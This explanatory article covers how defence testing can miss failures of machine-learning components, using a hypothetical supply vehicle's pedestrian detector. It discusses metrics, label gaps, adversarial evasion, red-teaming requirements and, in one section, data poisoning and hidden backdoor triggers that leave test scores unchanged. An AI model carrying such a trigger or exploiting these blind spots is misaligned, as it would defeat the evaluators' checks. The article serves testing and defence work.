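# Why conventional testing can miss failures of machine learning in defence systems

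## How defence systems are tested and what a learned component changes

Test and evaluation means gathering evidence about how a system behaves (testing) and judging that evidence against stated criteria (evaluation). Armed forces rely on it to decide whether to buy a vehicle, weapon or computer program, and later whether troops may use it. The established methods were developed for machinery and hand-written software. Defence equipment now also contains learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of a programmer's instructions. A common example is software that recognises objects in camera images. A learned component can pass every required test and still have a dangerous fault, and how the fault goes undetected depends on the test method.

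A hypothetical uncrewed ground vehicle carries supplies along tracks and through villages at up to 6 metres per second, about 22 kilometres an hour. A camera at the front sends images to a detector, a neural network that marks each place in the image where a person may be and gives it a score between 0 and 1. The braking function, a short hand-written program, then discards detections below a fixed score, works out whether any remaining person is in the vehicle's path, and applies the brakes if so.

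Suppose a vehicle travelling at 6 metres per second starts braking half a second after it detects a pedestrian, then slows by 4 metres per second every second. It covers 6 × 0.5 = 3 metres during the delay and 6² ÷ (2 × 4) = 4.5 metres while braking, 7.5 metres in all. If the detector first reports the pedestrian at 5 metres, only 2 metres remain for braking, and the vehicle hits the person at about 4.5 metres per second. If the detector never reports the pedestrian, the vehicle hits the person at full speed, even though the braking code has worked as intended. Stopping for people is therefore a safety-critical function, one whose failure could directly lead to death, serious injury or the loss of the system. Engineers cannot simply lower the score required for a detection until the detector misses nobody, because the vehicle would then also brake for things like shadows and block the road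 behind it.

### From requirement to service

The sequence begins with a requirement, a written statement of what the equipment must do. Military staffs draw it up from what commanders need. In the United States, a new joint process for this work replaced the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System on 15 January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. The programme manager, the official in charge of the purchase, turns the requirement into a specification and a contract. For the vehicle, one line might require it to stop before reaching any person in its path, by day or night, at any permitted speed. This stage produces the criteria for judging all later results. US policy calls for testers to be involved from this point, to make sure that what the requirement demands can be measured. In practice, their involvement at this stage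 has often been minimal, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025).

The contractor and government engineers carry out developmental testing while the design can still change, to find faults and check the system against its specification. They start with the parts, testing the brakes on a rig and the camera in a climate chamber. They then test the braking function on a bench with simulated detections, and eventually the complete vehicle on a closed track with a dummy that slides into its path. The evidence consists of measurements, logs and lists of defects for the contractor to correct. Programmes often cite problems found in testing as a cause of delay. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, attributes much of the delay to unrealistic plans that testing exposes (*Weapon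 Systems Testing*, 2025).

A system safety review runs alongside the tests. Safety engineers list the hazards, meaning ways the system could hurt people or destroy equipment, and rate each by the severity and probability of the accident. A briefing from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) explains how this works under MIL-STD-882E, the US military standard for system safety. The severity category and probability level combine into a risk assessment code. Where representative data exist, engineers should generally prefer measured rates to verbal descriptions such as "improbable", which generally means a probability of less than one in a million. The standard reserves the lowest probability level for hazards that the designers have eliminated, so training, warnings and protective equipment cannot bring a hazard down to that level. For software, the danger a function poses also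 determines its level of rigour, meaning the analysis and test tasks it must pass.

The review produces a record of the remaining risks, which a named official must accept. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AFLCMCSUP* (2023), a safety supplement for one of the service's acquisition centres, provides for a database of high and serious risks that senior acquisition officials have accepted.

Operational testing assesses whether a system works for its mission when typical users operate it under realistic conditions. In the United States, the operational test agencies of the armed services do this under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024). For the main test, called initial operational test and evaluation, the agency needs trained operators and equipment from the production line or equivalent to it. It has to test the whole mission, with every supporting system that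 the mission needs. Contractor staff may take part only as far as they would in real operations, so that the manufacturer's best engineers cannot help the system pass. For the vehicle, a supply platoon would run convoys in dust and darkness, against an opposing force that jams its radios. The test leads to findings on operational effectiveness (whether a unit with this equipment can do its job) and suitability (whether the unit can operate and maintain it in the field). Separate live-fire tests examine survivability and lethality.

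The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an office that Congress created in 1983, must approve the operational test plans of major programmes and reports to Congress on the results. The office lost more than half its staff and reduced the number of programmes it oversees from 251 to 152, according to *POGO Preserves Hidden DOT&E Operational Testing Documents* (Project On Government Oversight, an advocacy group, August 2026). *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reported a watchdog's finding that workforce reductions had let weapons reach troops with undocumented shortfalls.

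Officials use all this to decide whether to accept a system. A major programme must complete its initial operational test before the decision on full-rate production, and the programme manager must also obtain any certifications that apply, such as those for safety or airworthiness. The US Army has a further step called materiel release, which clears equipment for soldiers to use. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024), a briefing from an Army aviation safety office, treats safety certification as one input to that release.

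Testing can resume once equipment is in service. The Department of Defense's instruction provides for follow-on operational tests after a modification, a visible loss of performance, or a change in mission, environment or threat. These tests may also confirm that the contractor has fixed an earlier deficiency. For systems that evolve quickly, including AI-enabled ones, the instruction calls for "more dynamic" follow-on testing.

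The department wants to make these separate stages a continuous, overlapping process in which testers join early and developmental and operational testers share data. GAO found in December 2025 that this change was furthest along in the policies for software and urgent purchases, while the policies for the programmes that receive most of the weapons funding still largely lacked iterative testing.

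### The US rules for AI-enabled systems

Two documents adapt this sequence to AI. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets the rules for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Its procedures focus on supervised learning, which produced the vehicle's detector, and leave out generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. Testers may examine the AI model on its own, but they must evaluate it as part of the complete system, including its human operators. *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list under the department's newer name, the Department of War, showed no change to the manual in a version with entries up to July 2026.

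The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) covers the earlier stages. It offers government test teams methods for examining datasets, trained models and the systems around them. The guidebook is test guidance, which GAO notes is generally optional, whereas programmes must follow policies such as the manual.

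The Department of Defense's companion guidebook on autonomous systems distinguishes autonomy from AI, two terms that people often use interchangeably. Autonomy means that a machine performs a task without outside control, and AI is one way to achieve it. Evaluators should judge the supply vehicle, an autonomous system, by whether the supplies arrive and nobody gets hurt. The detector is an AI component, which its developers will describe mainly by technical measures of performance. The guidebook also observes that removing the human operator shifts responsibility for safety from the user towards the designer, developer and tester.

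### How a neural network acquires its behaviour

Much software that was once called AI consists of rules that people wrote and can read. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems calls this procedural AI and treats it as "just software", to which standard test methods apply. In machine learning, developers instead fit a procedure to many examples, with corrective feedback when the output is wrong.

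For the vehicle's detector, the developers would collect images and pay people to draw a box around every person in them. These boxes are the labels. To a computer, an image of 640 by 480 pixels with three colour values per pixel is a list of 921,600 numbers. The network passes the list through layers of simple units. A typical unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not:

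y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next, and the last layer produces the scores. The weights w and constants b are the network's parameters. Most of them start as random numbers, so the scores are useless at first.

Training changes the parameters a little at a time. The training program runs a labelled image through the network and computes a loss, a number that grows with the size of the error. One common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the score for the right answer. If a person is present, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a score of 0.1 gives 2.30. Calculus then shows, for each parameter, how the loss L would change if that parameter rose slightly, and the program moves the parameter a small step in the opposite direction:

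new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. After many such steps, the network gives high scores to people in the training images and, if training goes well, to people in other images.

Nobody in this process writes a rule for what a person looks like, and inspecting the finished network does not reveal one. An engineer can find the line in the braking function that compares a distance with the stopping distance and check it against the specification, but the detector has no corresponding line. A single weight contributes to the scores of many different images, and its effect depends on the other weights. Computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, which generally have no straightforward interpretation in terms of the problem, according to the Department of Defense's AI guidebook. Techniques for explaining a model's outputs can sometimes show when and why it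 fails, but they do not turn the weights into a specification. Repeated training on the same data can also produce different models, and the Department of Defense tells testers in its manual to take this into account.

Since the parameters cannot show what the network will do, the evidence has to come from running it on data. The manual distinguishes four datasets:

- Training data, from which the model learns. Evaluators may not use them to judge operational performance.
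- Validation data, which come from the same population as the training data. Developers use them to follow the learning and to tune hyperparameters, the settings that control training, such as the step size η.
- Test data, which show the capabilities and limits of the finished model. They may come from the same population again, and developers and testers share them.
- Independent test data, which share no item with the other sets and which the testers keep from the developer. They have to represent operational use and include unfamiliar examples as well as familiar ones.

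Developers keep test images separate from training images because a network with enough parameters can fit its training images almost perfectly, including incidental details of lighting and background, and still do badly on new ones. Developers who repeatedly adjust their settings to improve the score on one dataset also gradually fit the model to that dataset.

How well a model appears to perform also depends on the measure used. The manual's glossary defines accuracy as the percentage of outputs that are correct, precision as the share of reported detections that are right, and recall as the share of actual cases that the model finds. If 100 of 10,000 images from the vehicle's camera show a person, a detector that never reports anybody is right 9,900 times and has an accuracy of 99%. Its recall is zero because it misses every person, and a vehicle that relied on it to avoid people could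 run them over.

### Software bugs and learned failures

Every part of the vehicle's chain except the detector is ordinary software and can fail in ordinary ways. The camera driver may swap the red and blue values, a message may reach the braking function a second late, or a programmer may have mixed up feet and metres. Conventional tests still find these faults. An engineer feeds in a known input, compares the result with the specified output, traces any difference to a line of code, corrects it and runs the test again.

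A learned component can fail without any error in its code. Suppose a detector finds people who are standing or walking but gives a low score to a soldier lying in tall grass, because its training images contained hardly anyone in that position. The program has executed every instruction correctly, so developers will find nothing in the code to repair. They have to add images and train the detector again, which may alter parameters that also affect how well it detects the people it found before.

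A software bug and a weakness in the model can be hard to tell apart by their effects. Swapped colour values also make the detector miss people, and a team that blames the model for this bug may spend months collecting images it does not need. Both kinds of problem can also arise when engineers fit the network into the vehicle's small computer. They often compress the model to do this, for instance by rounding its parameters, and under the Department of Defense's manual, evaluators consider how such a conversion affects performance. A conventional check helps a good deal here. Testers run the original and compressed detectors on the same images and compare the scores. If the scores agree, the conversion has not harmed performance on those images, but the original detector may still be poor at detecting people in tall grass.

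### Five assumptions of conventional testing

The conventional test sequence relies on assumptions that test plans rarely need to state for a gearbox or a hand-written program. Five of these assumptions matter for the detector.

1. **A specification exists:** for any input that a tester chooses, someone can state the right output independently of the system, and so mark the result as a pass or a failure.
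2. **Covering the structure means covering the behaviour:** tests that have exercised every part of a program's code have also exercised the different things that the program can do.
3. **Trials are independent samples of real use:** each test run adds fresh information and comes from the same range of conditions as service, so the failure rate in trials is a fair estimate of the failure rate in the field.
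4. **A result holds until a declared change:** a system that passed last year will behave the same way this year unless someone has announced a modification to it or to its use.
5. **Tested parts predict the whole:** if the camera, the detector, the braking function and the brakes each meet their own specifications and the connections between them work, the vehicle will stop for people.

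## Test cases chosen by input class, and inputs chosen by an adversary

The supply vehicle must stop for any person in its path, by day or night, and no test team can stage every such encounter. Testers of ordinary software use equivalence partitioning, boundary values and combinatorial designs to reduce the number of cases.

### Deriving test cases from a requirement

In equivalence partitioning, the tester divides the possible inputs into input classes and assumes that the software handles every input in a class alike, so one test can represent the whole class. Suppose the specification requires the braking function to ignore detections with a score below 0.50. Scores below 0.50 form one class, scores from 0.50 to 1 form another, and two tests, at 0.20 and 0.80, cover both. The assumption is justified because a single comparison in the code sends every score in a class down the same branch.

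Programmers often make mistakes at the edges of classes, so testers add boundary values, here 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. If the programmer wrote "greater than 0.50" instead of "at least 0.50", the function wrongly ignores a detection that scores exactly 0.50. The tests at 0.20 and 0.80 would not reveal this mistake.

Combinatorial testing deals with several factors at once. For a track test of the whole vehicle, the factors might be light, the distance at which a dummy steps out, and the dummy's clothing. Three values of each give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. A t-way design is a set of tests in which, for any t of the factors, every combination of their values occurs at least once. With t = 2, there are three pairs of factors and nine combinations of values for each pair, 27 in all. One test covers three of them, so nine tests are enough if none repeats a pair:

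| Light | Dummy at 8–12 m | Dummy at 12–20 m | Dummy at 20–30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | dark clothing | white clothing | reflective clothing |
| Dusk | white clothing | reflective clothing | dark clothing |
| Night | reflective clothing | dark clothing | white clothing |

The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors with three values each have 59,049 combinations, but a two-way design can cover every pair of values in fewer than 20 tests. It can miss failures that occur only when three particular values are combined. A vehicle that fails only at night, at 20–30 metres and with a dummy in dark clothing would pass all nine tests above.

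These techniques work when someone can state the correct result for each case, when one case can represent its class, and when a programmer can trace a failed case to a defect and fix it. The vehicle's detector meets none of these conditions.

### Labels in place of a specification

For the braking function, the tester works out the right answer from the specification. No specification lists the pixel patterns that show a person, so the tester checks the detector's output against boxes drawn by human annotators. These boxes are the detector's test oracle, the reference for judging whether an output is right. In *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) write that a comprehensive oracle for machine learning is often infeasible and that reliable test data is laborious to collect.

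Annotators overlook many objects when they label images. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had workers relabel four widely used image collections, with at least 11 people judging what each object was. The number of labelled objects rose by 60% in KITTI (street scenes) and 40% in COCO (everyday scenes), but by only 5% and 9% in the other two. Experts who checked a sample of KITTI images found that 41.5% of the visible objects had no label in the original set, and 11.6% still had none after relabelling.

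Part of the difference in KITTI arises because its annotators, following the dataset's rules, marked some regions as "don't care" and left the objects there unlabelled. Many of the other missing objects are tiny or ambiguous. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall on which the annotators largely agreed, the missing labels were equal to 2.4% of the original number in KITTI and 7.3% in COCO. Pedestrians are still a weak point. A separate re-check of KITTI, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), raised the number of labelled pedestrians from 896 to 1,567.

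Whether small objects matter depends on the use. Suppose an object h metres high and d metres away appears 500 × h ÷ d pixels tall in the vehicle's camera image. A standing person of 1.7 metres is 113 pixels tall at 7.5 metres, the vehicle's stopping distance, and 40 pixels tall at about 21 metres. If labels are missing only for standing people who appear smaller than that, those people are still too far away for the vehicle to need to brake. But a soldier lying down, perhaps 0.4 metres high, is only 27 pixels tall at the stopping distance, so the stricter count would leave him out.

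Missing labels can inflate a detector's measured recall, because people who are hard for an annotator to see are often hard for the network too. Suppose annotators label 800 of the 1,000 people in a set of test images, and a detector finds 780 of those 800 and 40 of the other 200. Its reported recall is 780 ÷ 800 = 97.5%, but its true recall is 820 ÷ 1,000 = 82%. The test also counts the 40 correct but unlabelled detections as false alarms. Penquitt and colleagues found that better labels changed detectors' scores but left their ranking largely stable. Poor labels therefore do less harm when a buyer compares two products than when an acceptance test compares one product with a fixed threshold.

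Test teams can reduce the problem by having several people label each image independently, and by auditing a sample to estimate how many people in the images are still unlabelled. They also have to be careful how they present the question, because annotators in some of the collections tended to confirm a suggested answer when they saw one.

### Different results within one class

Testers of conventional software assume that inputs exercising the same code either all fail or all pass. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) point out that this assumption does not hold for neural networks, which can give a different answer when an image is slightly altered.

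Track tests of passenger cars show similar unevenness in complete systems. In *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), the American motoring organisation AAA tested the automatic brakes of four cars. Each car drove at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road, five times in each condition. The dummy wore either its standard clothes or road workers' fluorescent and reflective clothing. The table gives the number of runs out of five in which the car avoided the dummy.

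| Car | Day, standard clothes | Day, high-visibility | Night, standard clothes | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The Accord's five night runs with standard clothes belong to one input class. In two runs the car gave no warning and hit the dummy at about 40 km/h. In another it braked late and hit the dummy at 17.5 km/h, and in the remaining two it stopped more than a metre short. A team that tested this class with a single run could have recorded either a complete success or a complete failure.

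The results also show why factors need to be tested together. High-visibility clothing made no difference to the Accord by day, so testing the clothing only in daylight would have revealed no problem. A two-way design also tests reflective clothing at night. Five runs is a small sample, however, and if clothing had no effect at night, both of the Accord's successes would still have fallen in the standard-clothes group about 22% of the time.

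A larger experiment makes chance a less likely explanation. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) reports 167 night trials of three small sport utility vehicles, run for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The trials combined two crossing directions, three levels of road lighting and four outfits, with two added conditions using high-beam headlights. A Honda CR-V hit the pedestrian dummy in 84% of its trials, a Mazda CX-5 in 88% and a Subaru Forester in 2%. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed in any trial in which the dummy wore black clothes with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a person.

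Testing only the boundary values, here the darkest and brightest settings, would also have missed the CR-V's best result. With the dummy in white, the car reduced its speed by an average of 0% without road lighting, 95% at 10 lux and 62% at 20 lux. On another car, the middle setting might give the worst result. The CR-V averages each come from a handful of trials, so part of the drop from 95% to 62% may be due to chance.

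The CR-V had earlier earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's standard night test, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). The test's dummies all wear black shirts and blue trousers, so one outfit represents every pedestrian. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard mannequins may encourage manufacturers to design systems too narrowly. Neither group of testers examined the cars' software, and their results cannot show whether the detector, another sensor or the braking logic was at fault.

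### Failures without a line to correct

When the braking function ignores a score of exactly 0.50, the programmer changes one comparison and runs the test again. The detector's developers can't fix an error by changing one line of code, so they have to retrain it.

Even counting the defects is difficult. A detector that misses 300 images of soldiers lying in grass may have one weakness or several. Aghababaeyan and colleagues grouped misclassified images by visual features and kind of error, and treated each group as one fault. Testers can use these groups as a list of defects, provided that the images in each group fail for the same reason.

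Checking a repair takes more work too. If the developers added the 300 failed images to the training data, retesting on them proves little, because the network may have learned only those images. The tester needs new images of soldiers lying in grass and also has to repeat the cases that the detector passed before.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, concludes that only statistics over many cases, not individual counterexamples, can show whether a learned component is acceptable. A buyer may accept one error in 10,000. The argument is sound when errors are scattered at random. But errors that share a cause, such as a person's posture, all affect the same people, and whether anyone notices depends on which statistic is used.

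### Pass criteria that hide the hazard

Accuracy is useless as a pass mark for the vehicle, since a detector that never reports anybody can score 99%. Precision and recall separate false alarms from misses:

precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP)

recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN)

Here TP (true positives) counts correct detections, FP (false positives) false alarms, and FN (false negatives) missed people.

Precision depends heavily on the mix of test images. Suppose a detector finds 95% of people and raises a false alarm in 1% of empty frames. On 10,000 frames of which 100 show one person each, it makes 95 correct reports and 99 false ones, a precision of 49%. If 5,000 of the frames show one person each, the same detector makes 4,750 correct reports and 50 false ones, a precision of 99%. Accuracy also depends on the mix. In an example from Wiesbrock, a classifier that correctly identifies 95% of cats and 85%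 of dogs has an accuracy of 94% on a set with nine cats for every dog, and 86% when the proportions are reversed.

Recall depends on the mix of people in the test set, though not on the number of empty frames. Suppose a test set shows 900 people standing and 100 lying down, and the detector finds 98% of the first group and 30% of the second. Overall recall is (882 + 30) ÷ 1,000 = 91.2%. A vehicle that misses seven in ten people lying in its path would therefore meet a contract requirement of 90%. Reporting recall by subgroup exposes the weakness, but only if someone thought to record posture with the labels.

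Recall measured on single frames can also mislead. Suppose a vehicle approaches 100 people and its camera takes 50 frames of each. One detector misses ten people in every frame and finds the other 90 in every frame. Another misses each person in five scattered frames. Both have a recall of 90%. A vehicle using the first detector would drive into ten people, while one using the second would probably hit nobody, because it would detect each missed person in the next frame.

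A count of collisions avoided can include runs in which the system being tested did nothing. In AAA's daytime runs with standard clothes, the Tesla's automatic brakes never engaged. The car avoided a collision in three runs because it slows by itself when the driver releases the accelerator.

A pass criterion closer to the hazard would require the detector to report the person before the vehicle comes within 7.5 metres. The detector would have to do this in a stated share of approaches for each listed combination of light, clothing and posture. A second criterion would cap the number of needless stops per kilometre. How to balance the two depends on the mission. In *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a National Academies committee advised the US Air Force that a system for fixing and targeting may need high precision even if that lowers recall, while high recall may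 suit surveillance better. The supply vehicle needs high recall near its path and enough precision to keep a convoy moving.

### Average error and worst-case error

All these measures average over a sample of encounters. If the detector fails on one unusual pattern in a million, its average hardly changes, but an opponent who knows the pattern can present it every time.

Let f be the detector, x₁ to xₙ the test images and y₁ to yₙ their labels. Let ℓ equal 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. An ordinary test measures the average error:

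average error = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Now let the opponent add a change δ to each image, with a size ‖δ‖ of at most ε. The size could be the largest change to any single colour value. The test then has to measure a different quantity:

worst-case error = (1/n) Σᵢ max{ ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

When an adversary chooses the input, an image counts as an error if any permitted change to it makes the output wrong. Leaving the image unchanged is also permitted, so the worst-case error rate is at least as high as the average error rate, and it can be much higher.

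The weighted sum in a single unit of the network shows how this happens. Suppose the unit has 921,600 inputs between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of the image, and every weight has a size of 0.001. Random camera noise of 0.01 per value raises some terms and lowers others, so the sum typically moves by only about 0.01. If every change of 0.01 instead pushes the sum in the same direction, the sum moves by 921,600 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 9.2. Small changes can accumulate in the same way in a real network, which has many layers. Tests with random noise therefore give little information about the worst case.

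An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model. The alteration can be visible and physical. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2019), cited an altered stop sign that a machine-learning system read as a 45 mph speed limit, although a human would still recognise it as a stop sign. For a language model, the alteration may be an instruction hidden in a document that the model retrieves.

Specialists disagree about how much this matters in the field. The National Academies committee found that existing research considers attacks that need unimpeded access to the model, and judged such attacks unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with normal cyber defences. It also acknowledged that attacks developed on one model often work on another, and that camouflage requires no access to the model. A ground vehicle is also more exposed than a server on a guarded network, because an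 enemy who captures the vehicle has the model.

*SABER*, DARPA's summary of a programme on battlefield AI, noted that researchers usually test these attacks under far more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield, and that nobody had practically demonstrated them in operational settings. It called the operational risks "largely unknown". Laboratory work has established that the weakness exists, but not how often an enemy could exploit it in dust, at changing angles and against several sensors.

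### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Opponents can also act before the model exists. The Department of Defense's manual defines data poisoning as manipulating the data used in training, validation or testing to produce undesirable outcomes. Crude poisoning lowers the model's overall performance, which an ordinary test on clean data can reveal.

A hidden trigger, also called a backdoor or trojan, is harder to find. The poisoned model behaves normally until a particular pattern appears in its input, and then gives the output the attacker wants. If a clean detector and a poisoned one agree on every image without the trigger, their error rates on a test set can differ by at most the share of test images that contain the trigger. The testers do not know the trigger, so this share is normally zero, and the two detectors get the same score no matter how many ordinary images are added.

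The National Academies committee called testing against all possible triggers intractable. Even a patch of 10 by 10 pixels in two colours allows 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 10³⁰.

The alternative is to inspect the model itself. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme in 2019 to do this. The programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations obtain models from suppliers or public collections and cannot see how they were trained. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods.

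Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters without running the model. It is fast, and it works best on small models when the inspector has reference models for comparison. On large models, a trojan's traces become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that would produce the suspicious behaviour. It needs much more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. Methods developed for images often failed on language, and Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection obsolete for large language models, whose triggers can be abstract ideas or the context of a conversation.

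The programme also found triggers that nobody had planted. A network can learn a false shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker may be able to exploit it like a deliberate trigger. Inspectors may therefore be unable to tell sabotage from poor training, although searching for triggers is useful in either case. Repair is less advanced than detection. Removing a known trojan without damaging normal performance is still an unsolved problem, and a defender who has tried cannot be sure that the model is clean.

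### Tests without labels and coverage of datasets

Some proposed remedies extend conventional techniques. Metamorphic testing works without an oracle by checking how outputs relate to each other. If the tester shifts an image 20 pixels to the left, the detector's boxes should move by the same amount. If the tester darkens the image slightly, the detector should still find the same people. Nobody has to label the new images. Seif and colleagues describe a tool called DeepTest that searches for difficult cases by changing brightness, contrast, position, scale and rotation.

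Metamorphic testing detects only one kind of error, inconsistency. A detector that never reports anybody is consistent, so it passes every test of this kind. As Wiesbrock notes, the method also multiplies the test cases without showing how common each situation is in service. It is a good way to find faults with little effort, but it gives a poor estimate of safety.

Testers can apply combinatorial designs to a dataset as well as to a track test. They tag each image with its light, distance and clothing, then calculate the share of possible combinations that the dataset contains. If only night with reflective clothing is missing from the 27 pairs above, two-way coverage is 26 ÷ 27 = 96%. A list of the missing pairs is more useful than this percentage, because the missing pair is the one in which the Accord hit the dummy every time. The Department of Defense's manual suggests similar measures,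 which compare the feature interactions in a dataset with those in the operational environment.

However, full coverage guarantees little. One image is enough to mark a combination as covered, although the Accord's results show that one case cannot represent its class. Coverage also includes only the factors that were tagged, so a dataset can contain every combination of light, distance and clothing but no images of people lying down.

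Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried a measure that needs no tags. They used an existing image network to turn each picture into a list of numerical features, and put the lists for a test set in the rows of a matrix V. They then calculated its geometric diversity:

G = det(V × Vᵀ)

This determinant is the square of the volume that the rows span. Near-duplicate images have rows that point in almost the same direction, which brings the volume close to zero, while dissimilar images increase it. In experiments with four datasets and five networks, more diverse test sets tended to reveal more faults, and diversity indicated this better than measures of neuron coverage did. Testers can use this result to choose which images to label first. The method depends on the image network detecting the differences that matter, and a network trained on everyday photos may barely distinguish a soldier in grass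 from grass alone.

### Robustness training and certified bounds

Developers can train a model on altered inputs, a method called robustness training or adversarial training. In each step, the program searches for a permitted change to the input that makes the loss large, then adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. The aim is to minimise an approximation of the worst-case error.

The National Academies committee reported that performance often falls as robustness rises, that researchers do not understand this trade-off even on standard datasets, and that defences designed for known attacks are ineffective against new ones. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose ordinary training gives the detector a recall of 97% in normal encounters and 20% under attack, and robustness training gives 93% and 60%. If a share p of encounters involves an attack, the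 two detectors find equally many people when:

0.97(1 − p) + 0.20p = 0.93(1 − p) + 0.60p

The solution is p ≈ 0.09, or about one attack in every eleven encounters. If attacks are rarer than that, the hardened detector would miss more people overall. It might still be the better choice on a route where the enemy can place prepared objects.

A certified bound is a mathematical proof that no permitted change can alter a given output. For the unit with 921,600 inputs, no change of up to 0.01 per value can move the sum by more than 9.2. If the sum is 10 above the detection threshold, the detection is safe against every such change, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Testing cannot give that assurance. In a deep network, the bounds have to be calculated through every layer, and they usually become looser along the way.

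According to the National Academies committee, certification has worked only in rather restrictive cases, and it often reduces performance and requires a great deal of computing. The committee noted progress for changes confined to one patch of an image. A certificate also covers only the images and kinds of change it was calculated for. A bound on faint changes to every pixel would not have covered the reflective strips that defeated two of the cars.

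### Red teams and the live-fire requirement

A red team plays the opponent and looks for ways to make the system fail. Unlike a fixed set of test cases, it can combine methods, follow up a weakness and ignore the categories in the test plan. Under the Department of Defense's manual, live-fire testing of AI-enabled systems must include counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction. Interrogation means querying the system to learn about it, and extraction means retrieving specific information or features from data. Testers must also consider the larger attack surface that the data, model and sensors create. The requirement lists the types of attack but does not specify their strength or how much the attackers may know, so two programmes could run very different tests and both comply.

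Some tools for such tests come from DARPA's programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), announced in 2019 because existing defences protected only against specific, pre-defined attacks. According to DARPA's *GARD* summary, attacks were coming to need less knowledge of the target and to withstand countermeasures better. Researchers in the programme used the test environment Armory, which DARPA (2021) described as a way to repeat and vary attack scenarios, so that a defence has to work against a range of attacks. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that DARPA had handed defensive tools from GARD to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

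A newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to create a red team that can assess complete systems under operational conditions. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said that no well-developed capability for this existed, according to DARPA. The test systems are a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team has to consider effects on several sensors at once, and will receive different amounts of information about the systems so that DARPA can compare the results. This comparison is relevant to the dispute about access. In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend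 military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract for BAE Systems.

A red team that finds no weaknesses may have lacked time, skill or access, so its report should state how much of each it had. Hidden triggers are hard to find even for a good team, so the National Academies committee proposed testing the safeguards around the model. Testers make the model fail through a simulated backdoor and check whether a separate monitor detects the abnormal behaviour. On the supply vehicle, they could install a detector that ignores people beside a chosen marker and check whether an independent obstacle sensor still stops the vehicle.

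## Software safety levels and code coverage

Test cases and red teaming check how software responds to particular inputs. For the most dangerous functions, US system safety rules also require an analysis of the code, which can reveal faults that no test triggered. Analysts can examine the code for the supply vehicle's braking function in the usual way. The vehicle's detector, however, consists of a short program and millions of weights, and analysing the program reveals almost nothing about which people the detector will miss.

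### From hazard to level of rigour

Safety engineers rate a mechanical hazard by the severity and probability of the accident it could cause. For software, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, replaces probability with the degree of control the software has over the hardware, because engineers have no historical data from which to estimate how often a single software function will fail.

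Engineers begin with the severity of the possible accident:

- **Catastrophic (1):** a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant damage to the environment, or a loss of at least $10 million.
- **Critical (2):** a permanent partial disability, injuries that put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
- **Marginal (3):** an injury that costs at least one working day, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
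- **Negligible (4):** anything less serious.

They then assign a software control category. The right-hand column of this table applies the categories to different designs of the supply vehicle.

| Control category | Role of the software | Example for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, and nothing else can detect a fault and intervene | Its detections alone trigger the brakes |
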